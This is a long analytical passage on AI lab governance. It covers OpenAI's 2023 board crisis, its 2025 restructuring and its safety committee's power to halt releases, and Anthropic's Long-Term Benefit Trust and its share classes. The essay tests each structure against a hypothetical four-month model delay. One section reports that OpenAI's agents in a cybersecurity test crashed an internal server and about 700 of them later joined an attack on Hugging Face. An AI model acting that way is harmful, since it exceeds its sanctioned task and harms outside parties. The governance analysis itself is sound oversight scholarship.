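Better preparation would probably have helped the board more than a better explanation. Murati and Sutskever knew the board's case as well as anyone, had supplied much of it, and signed the letter anyway. The prospect of collapse changed their minds, and a fuller press release would not have removed that threat. The directors needed to find a successor who would agree to stay, talk to Microsoft about computing power before the announcement, and reassure employees about their shares. They had done none of this, and they went through two interim chief executives in three days. An honest account on Friday evening might still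 have stopped the letter from gathering hundreds of names, since most of the people who signed it knew far less than Murati did. By Monday, when Microsoft's offer was public, it was probably too late for either preparation or explanation to help.

### A delay instead of a dismissal

The November 2023 firing provides little direct evidence about whether staff and investors would defeat a board that ordered the four-month delay, because no model release was at issue. They would have far less to lose from the delay. It would cost the example company 0.6% of its value, so an employee with $1 million in shares would lose about $6,000, compared with $1 million if the company collapsed. Few employees would resign over that, and Microsoft would have no reason to prepare hundreds of job offers.

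A board that ordered a delay could also defend its decision more easily. The reviewers' report would be in writing, the directors could describe the danger without exposing a confidential source, and the order would have an end date. If the chief executive agreed with the reviewers, the staff would probably treat the delay as an ordinary management decision.

The events of 2023 matter if the chief executive opposes a delay that the directors order. The chief executive can tell the staff that the delay is needless, warn investors that competitors are catching up, and report at the next board meeting that the tests have gone well. The board's final remedy is dismissal, so its power to insist on a delay depends on whether it could survive dismissing the chief executive. A chief executive who has already returned over the board's objections has less reason to fear dismissal for resisting its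 next order.

The directors would also need to hear about the danger. After the review, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and a board committee on its mission and strategy, which could help a warning get past an unwilling executive. But Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that the dismissal had left safety worse off, because the directors who cared most about it and several leading researchers had gone. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024 the company dissolved Campbell's team and another that worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. A different group tests models before release, but members of the two dissolved teams were among the employees most likely to ask a board for four more months.

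## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its safety conditions

After Altman's return, OpenAI's nonprofit still had legal control of the business, but by late 2024 OpenAI planned to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could block the plan. After a year of talks with them, the nonprofit kept its power over the company's board and kept a safety committee that can stop a model release.

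### Why attorneys general could bargain

A charity has beneficiaries instead of owners, and the state attorney general enforces its purpose on their behalf. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that gives California's attorney general a similar role, even over nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with headquarters in San Francisco, so it had to deal with both attorneys general.

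Either official could have asked a court to block the restructuring as a misuse of charitable assets. OpenAI had little time for a long lawsuit, because SoftBank, a major investor, had made part of its funding conditional on the restructuring being completed. The officials could therefore set conditions in return for a promise not to object. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired the investment bank Moelis to help analyse the deal.

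Members of the public could only ask the officials to act. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, but they had no right to a hearing or a ruling. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

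### From the first plan to the final deal

Jennings opened the Delaware review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan appeared. That December, OpenAI publicly argued that competing at the largest scale would take far more capital than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Under the plan, the nonprofit would receive shares in a new PBC and spend the proceeds on charity, but would no longer oversee the business.

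Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal and AI safety groups, opposed this in an open letter to both officials in April 2025. The signatories, who included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argued that control was the nonprofit's most important asset. They said the nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, and that no amount of grant money could replace the power to stop a dangerous product.

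On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. OpenAI mentioned conversations with civic leaders as well as with the two attorneys general's offices. Critics may have influenced the attorneys general, who were the only ones who could have gone to court.

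The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, so the Foundation exchanged its claim on all profits above the caps for a fixed share of the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it. OpenAI's purchase commitment will not fall if the Foundation holds back a model.

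The two officials obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still calls the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but also a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

### What the Foundation kept

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The California memorandum describes the power to appoint as "sole" but not the power to remove, so other stockholders might also have some power of removal. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares that vote for directors.

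The company's charter also requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide "safety and security issues", and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests. For the rest of OpenAI's business, directors must still balance those interests against others, as Delaware's PBC statute requires. The rule's scope therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. A decision to launch a model before a rival does, for example, could be a matter of safety, commercial strategy or both.

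The Safety and Security Committee has the strongest practical power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, and it could only make recommendations to the board. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and the board gave the committee authority over releases. Under the 2025 terms, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt even a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

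### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test whether a new model could help cause severe harm through biology or chemistry, cyberattacks, or faster AI research. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached either level and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

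Before the release, the committee can ask for more data, require further safeguards or stop the launch. Its freedom to go beyond the thresholds matters because OpenAI writes them and can change them. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the framework was out of date by September 2026. OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, and it specified no safeguards for models with Critical capability, a rating OpenAI had already given its Astra model for cyberattacks. The company was working out protections for Astra as it went, and had promised in August to update the framework. OpenAI has since released Astra.

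In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. California can fine OpenAI for breaking it, but it is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. It mostly covers models that outsiders can use, and it allows OpenAI to seek outside input, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers. OpenAI could therefore break some of its stricter promises without breaking the California law, and the committee is the main check on those promises.

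### When the committee has intervened

Kolter testified about the committee's record in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said. On many other occasions, the committee had also held up a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

This is the best evidence that the committee's power is real. It answers an objection from Robert Weissman, a co-president of Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring closed because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Two delays of a week would show that managers accept short delays, but not whether they would accept one of four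 months. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has not yet asked for anything expensive.

The events that led to the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 are less reassuring. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

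The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded a halt in June. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation. The committee reviews release decisions on a schedule, but it learns of a danger during testing only if staff recognize its significance and report it, and in June they had not recognized it.

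### The four-month delay at OpenAI

Suppose the $500 billion company in the example has OpenAI's structure, and its reviewers report a 1% chance of disaster and ask for four more months. If the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree to the delay, the company waits and the committee has nothing to overrule. The committee's power to overrule matters if the chief executive instead decides that the model meets the thresholds and schedules the launch.

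The committee then has to find out that the reviewers disagree. Kolter receives whatever the PBC's directors receive, including any safety information. If the chief executive's summary leaves out the disagreement, Kolter may never hear of it unless a staff member uses a confidential channel or the committee asks to see the reviewers' own report.

Once informed, the committee would weigh the case very differently from an ordinary board, because it must ignore the $3 billion that waiting costs the company, a loss that concerns only stockholders. It would still have to consider the harm to everyone else, which averages $9 billion, so even a tiny risk would justify the delay unless waiting also hurt the public.

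A four-month delay would leave some people without a useful product. If the product would have been worth $2 billion more to them than its price, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeded about 0.2%. The reviewers' estimate of 1% is well above that. A director who wanted to launch could argue that a less careful rival would take the lead, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to fund safety research. OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles that the PBC must follow, supports this kind of argument because it states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society. Directors can therefore present commercial reasons as part of the mission, and a court would struggle to tell whether they were sincere.

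The Foundation also has money at stake. Its 26% share of a $3 billion loss is $780 million, not far below the $1 billion that it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. Its directors might see that as money taken from medical research. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule against considering stockholders' interests should keep them from considering this loss, but directors who also approve the grants may find it hard to ignore.

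If the committee orders a halt, the contract requires the company to obey. A stockholder who sued over the $3 billion would have almost no case, since the charter requires the directors to disregard that money. If the company's managers refused to comply, the Foundation could replace the PBC's directors, who could dismiss the managers. The committee would need a majority of the Foundation's board to replace the directors, and most members of that board also run the company.

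### Overlapping boards and missing staff

In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also served on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

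OpenAI's defenders can reply that the overlap creates no legal conflict on safety, because the directors must consider only the mission in both roles. Shared directors also know the business better than outsiders would. The arrangement is still a weak safeguard, because directors who have approved a budget that depends on a spring launch will not easily disregard it when they vote on safety. The annual training on their separate duties, which the California memorandum requires, is unlikely to change that.

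On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is the second Foundation director who is not also a director of the PBC, whose board he attends as a nonvoting observer. The attorneys general had given OpenAI until late October to name a second such director.

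In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he says his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. A committee member with these views is unlikely to think $4 billion is too much to pay for four months of testing. He can also follow a technical dispute between reviewers and managers without relying on either side's summary.

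Christiano's appointment improved the committee more than it changed the balance of the full board. The Foundation then had eleven directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. In a dispute with the company, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four of those nine for a majority.

The committee also needs staff, whatever its members' expertise. They are part-time, and without staff they depend on the people they are supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone working full time on oversight of the company. Taylor testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organization. The PBC must provide the Foundation with the people and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say in any disagreement about how much. The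 committee could therefore probably get staff if the rest of the Foundation's board supported the request.

Outsiders can see little of this. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public, and neither is the 2024 board resolution that defined its powers. The PBC must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked that the first report explain when the committee had delayed models and what it had known before the Hugging Face hack.

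### Dependence on two public officials

If OpenAI breaks its promises, Bonta's office can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The office also meets senior people from the PBC every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. These powers are considerable, but the elected officials who hold them have many other duties, and their successors may care less about AI. The officials also had the most leverage before the deal closed, when OpenAI needed something from them.

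The *Musk v. Altman* lawsuit tested whether a private person could enforce the nonprofit's purpose. As a donor, Musk could not sue the directors for breach of duty, so he argued that his early donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman had breached by building a business for private gain. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the Foundation, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company broken up. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, answered that the donations had no conditions attached and so had not created a trust.

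On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury therefore never decided which side was right. A claim of this kind must be filed within three years, and Musk sued in 2024. According to the Daily Journal, Musk dated the breach, or at least his discovery of it, to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit business dated from 2019.

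Musk called the outcome a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported in late May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and that a second phase, on his antitrust claims, might still go to trial. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and whether a donor who sued in time could enforce that purpose. For now, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with a clear right to enforce it.

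### A stock market listing

Their attention will be most important when OpenAI sells shares to the public. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible listing in 2027. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

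A listing need not weaken the Foundation, because public investors can buy shares with no say over the board, as they do at Meta. But banks selling the shares may prefer a simpler structure, and their best chance of getting one would be just before the sale, when OpenAI wants the money. The Foundation's board could agree, since the California memorandum leaves it the decision to give up the Class N shares, "if ever".

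The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and it can go to court if the directors seem to be breaking their duty to the mission, but it has no automatic veto. The Foundation must give advance notice of a change in the committee's powers only if the change is material, and the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice. The committee could therefore lose some authority without any change in who owns or controls OpenAI, and the public might learn of it only if the attorneys general objected.

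## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder share

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no general right to stop a model, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release through its safety committee. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust has shared its influence over the board with the seven co-founders, who can overrule it if the employees agree.

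### The trust as its lawyers designed it

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation when it created the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the founders added the trust because that legal form permits directors to hold back a model for the public's sake but does not require them to, and because they wanted directors to answer to someone other than investors.

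Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the design the three lawyers drafted for the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which let it elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. The stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organization.

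Most trusts exist for the benefit of named people. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim, and the LTBT's aim matches the company's. Like the directors, the trustees must use their powers to balance Anthropic's profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who thought a four-month delay would ruin the company could therefore oppose it in good conscience.

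Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse to protect customers' confidential data, or when the effort would be clearly unreasonable.

Anthropic's trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, as well as groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. At OpenAI, two attorneys general have that role. If Anthropic's trustees neglected the public, the people entitled to sue them would probably have profited from the neglect.

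### Slow appointments and unpublished terms

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. One was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left the trust in 2024 for a government post and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. By October 2026, the only original trustee still serving was the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

The trust was slow to choose directors. It picked its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later. In 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. For nearly three years, founders and investors had chosen most of the directors, while Anthropic grew from a small start-up into one of the leading AI labs.

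Critics also objected that outsiders could not check how strong the trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early essay on an effective altruism forum, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. The complaint persisted until just before the listing. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and able to fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed rules.

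Four days later, Anthropic published the rules. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed with its IPO prospectus.

The trustees' independence from investors is well supported. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management. Their expertise in AI safety is less evident. In October, Bernanke served alongside Shah, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security, and the remaining seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced another trustee in January, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but he was no longer listed in October.

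Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems right, since trustees with these careers can recognise a chief executive who is hiding something but would need help to judge whether a test of a model's abilities was sound.

### Five classes of shares

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special share that would give the co-founders collective voting control, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The resulting structure has five classes of stock, as set out on the cover of Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026, the *S-1/A-1*.

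| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
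| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers what stockholders normally decide, including mergers, stockholder proposals and the election of directors outside Class T. The founders' 50.1% of this vote does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, and new share issues cannot dilute it. Each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep control.

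The founders have somewhat more than 50.1% of the vote, because they vote their Class A shares too. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders hold 1.7 billion, about a tenth of that, so they cast at least 54% of the general vote. They will keep some votes even after they give shares away. Rijo found that two charities had signed irrevocable proxies letting Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote their stock.

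The founders vote their special share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow the same split as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders divided evenly over a takeover bid, with one abstaining, and 60% of Class A votes favoured the bid, 60% of the founders' votes would also favour it. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore leave the decision to ordinary investors, at least on matters outside the trust's control.

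Anthropic's employees vote through Class E stock, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as carrying a vote on specified protections. This gives them a formal say that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023, but anyone who joins a competitor loses the stock.

### Whether the trust controls four directors or three

The prospectus says the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, and the Journal counted four of seven. But Ortutay reports that the trust elects only three directly. Other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

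Both counts are accurate because Class T has four seats, and the trust can fill or empty three of them on its own but needs the founders' cooperation for the fourth. The prospectus allows for this by stating that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors.

The exception matters because the fourth Class T seat determines which side has a majority. If the trust and the founders came into conflict, each could count on at most three directors, and neither could appoint a loyal seventh director on its own. The director already in the seat would be hard to remove, since the trust would need the committee's consent and the founders have no vote on Class T seats. This director could be unusually independent, or just the person both sides found least objectionable.

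An empty seventh board seat would probably favour management. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company before the listing, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the charter let the chief executive break ties. If that rule still applies, the founders could keep the seat empty by refusing every nominee the trust proposed, and so win tied votes.

The founders' influence over this seat comes partly from the trust. Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company and does not need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee.

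### Who can change or end the trust

The 2023 design allowed changes in three ways. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees. Morley and colleagues called this last option a "failsafe" for stockholders and said the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

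Accounts from that period, which treat the failsafe as a tool for investors to use against the trust, are out of date. By October 2026, loops found, nothing in the charter itself let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The listing then gave the founders more than half of the general vote, so no majority of that vote can now form against their wishes unless they disagree among themselves.

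Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, writes that the founders can now overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. This implies that the founders cannot do so alone and that outside investors are no longer the main concern. Neither the lawyers' article nor Mowshowitz's list of main findings gives the percentage required. The trust agreement, now public, sets it, so any figure from before the listing needs checking against that text.

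This is a better safeguard against investors than the 2023 version, but a weaker one against the founders. If the trust used its seats to help dismiss Dario Amodei, the other founders might well side with him, and the employees could then do by vote what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to resign. Employees who cared about safety could also refuse to help the founders abolish the trust for commercial reasons. The employees' vote protects the trust only as long as they have more confidence in it than in management.

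### When the founders leave

The founder share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Public holders of Class A shares would then decide the general vote, including the election of directors outside Class T. The board would also split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could contest only about a third of the seats in any year. Most large American companies have given up staggered terms because they make boards slower to respond to stockholders.

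The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would gain influence as the founders left. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone who does not support the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but they would answer to an owner who did not want to enforce them.

### If management wants to wait

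Suppose the company facing the four-month delay has Anthropic's structure. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If they agree to wait, they need nobody else's permission. The first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders.

Investors could do very little about the $3 billion cost. They could ask for a vote on a proposal or campaign against the directors, but the founders would outvote them. Anthropic's prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. A suit over how the directors had balanced the competing interests would almost certainly fail, as it would at any Delaware public benefit corporation. Investors could still put pressure on the company by selling their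 shares or refusing to buy more, which the founders' votes could not prevent.

The founders would bear part of the cost. A founder who owned 1.4% of the example company, roughly what each owns of Anthropic, would lose about $42 million on paper. After giving away 80% of the stock, the founder would lose about $8 million out of a remaining fortune of $1.4 billion. These sums seem unlikely to change a founder's mind about a 1% chance of catastrophe, though fear of falling behind a rival might.

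### If management refuses to wait

If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide to release the model immediately, the trust, like the board, can veto the decision only when the case for release relies heavily on the risk from other developers' systems. For example, the trustees could veto the release if management argued that Anthropic's model would add little harm because a rival already sold one just as dangerous.

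Management can avoid the veto by making a different argument, such as that the reviewers had overestimated the danger or that the existing safeguards were good enough. The two officials could then decide alone. The policy is also the company's own document. Its first version, in 2023, required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, but gave the trustees no veto over them. In February 2026, the company dropped the policy's original promise to pause.

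Outside that situation, the trustees have to work through the directors. According to Popular AI, under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They have a right to advance notice of certain board actions, but officers decide on ordinary releases, so the trustees might first hear of the dispute from the press. They also have a broad right to request information, which helps if they already know what to ask for.

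The directors are better placed to hear complaints in time. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. California's SB 53 also requires the company to share safety staff's anonymous reports with its directors every quarter. A reviewer with an urgent complaint would do better to contact Narasimhan or Liddell than to wait for the next quarterly summary.

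Once the directors know, they can order the delay by majority vote. The three directors whom the trust freely elects would need one more vote, most plausibly from the seventh director. They would decide for themselves, because directors owe their duties to the corporation and its public benefit and do not take instructions from the trustees. The trust could replace any of its three with someone more cautious, but that would not add a fourth vote. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the trouble of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

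If the vote failed, the trust could not easily go to court either. Its single share, which has no financial rights, falls far short of the stake Delaware requires to sue over how the board balances interests. A larger stockholder who agreed with the trust would have to bring the suit, and the court would still give the board its usual deference.

Even after a successful vote, the board might have to dismiss a chief executive who defied it, a step at which OpenAI's directors failed in 2023. Anthropic's arrangement makes such a fight somewhat less likely, because the board's composition requires the trust and the founders to agree on a seventh director beforehand, but it does little to help the trust win one.

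The trust has less power than OpenAI's committee to stop a particular release, because the committee can do so by itself, whereas the trust needs a fourth director and enough time. The trust's advantage is that all its members are outsiders, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also run the business. The trustees chose the members of the safety and risk committee and could replace members who kept approving risky launches. They therefore have more influence over the next several releases than over the one in dispute.

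### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's warnings begin on the cover of its prospectus, where it calls its capital and governance structure "novel" and describes its directors' balancing duty. According to Lichtenberg, the prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz sums up one group of its disclosures with the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". An investor who later complained that a delay had cost money could hardly claim not to have been warned that the company might choose to delay.

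Unlike earlier promises by technology companies, these warnings are binding. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the motto created no legal duty. Anthropic's directors must take into account the purpose stated in its charter.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus nevertheless plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up to avoid it. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions as a mostly routine problem. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

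Securities law gives Anthropic a reason for this vagueness, because investors can sue more easily over a specific promise. But vague language also makes a costly delay harder for management to defend to investors, who would have less reason to be surprised if they had read an explicit warning.

Investors could also use the prospectus to argue against delay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to "close the loop" by having its AI improve its own successors, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If so, delaying a model that speeds up research would cost far more than four months of sales. If the delay cost $20 billion instead of $4 billion, the reviewers' 1% risk would no longer justify waiting even for the world as a whole, because waiting would avoid an average loss of only $10 billion. Directors who accepted the company's description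 of the race could reject the delay in good faith.

Anthropic amended the prospectus a week after filing it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports new text on AI safety, a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. Investors therefore received the additional safety text together with figures that make a pause in revenue harder to afford.

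Other commentators questioned how anyone could tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise. Experts cited by Ortutay thought the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell worried that people immersed in Silicon Valley, who sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, might not ask the right questions about it.

Anthropic has promised to publish a report each year, which is more than Delaware requires, starting with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Still, Anthropic chose the report's five goals, which include solving the technical problems of AI safety, and assessed its own results.

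The trustees contribute a closing commentary of about two pages, which may be more useful to them than their votes in some disputes. If management had released a model over its reviewers' objections, the trustees could disclose this in the commentary, subject to any duty of confidentiality, without first persuading a fourth director.

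## Independent guardians of a company's mission

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who may put the mission above profit. The usual reason to trust them is their independence, but a guardian can be independent in one sense and not in another. Two Harvard scholars argue that guardians can also be too independent, and that investors need a way to remove them.

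### What independence means

People who call a guardian independent may have any of these qualities in mind:

- No financial stake: the guardian gains nothing when the company's shares rise.
- No tie to management: the guardian does not owe the chief executive a job, a contract or a personal loyalty.
- No removal by investors: stockholders cannot vote the guardian out.
- Expertise in AI safety: the guardian can judge a technical claim without relying on the person who makes it.

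Each of these invented candidates for the board of the $500 billion company has exactly one of them.

| Candidate | No financial stake | No tie to management | No removal by investors | AI safety expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's lawyer, who draws a fixed salary and whom stockholders elected | Yes | No | No | No |
| The manager of a pension fund that owns 3% of the shares, whom stockholders elected | No | Yes | No | No |
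| The chief executive's brother, who owns $20 million of shares and whom a trust appointed | No | No | Yes | No |
| The head of safety testing, who owns shares and whom stockholders elected | No | No | No | Yes |

If the chief executive opposed the four-month delay, the lawyer could vote for it without losing money but might lose a job. The pension fund would bear 3% of the $3 billion cost, or $90 million. The brother would lose only about $120,000, but he would have to vote against his family. The head of testing would know best whether the danger was real, but works for the person who wants to launch.

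Official definitions usually cover only some of these qualities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California require most directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies, and the definition does not mention AI expertise.

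The power to remove directors can also be partial. Under OpenAI's charter, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. The Foundation then picks the replacements, so investors would gain little by using this power.

Anthropic's trustees are independent of outside investors and management, but few of them have a background in AI safety. Although investors could not remove OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 either, the directors' attempt to oust Sam Altman failed because their independence could not keep the staff from leaving.

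### The argument for a kill switch

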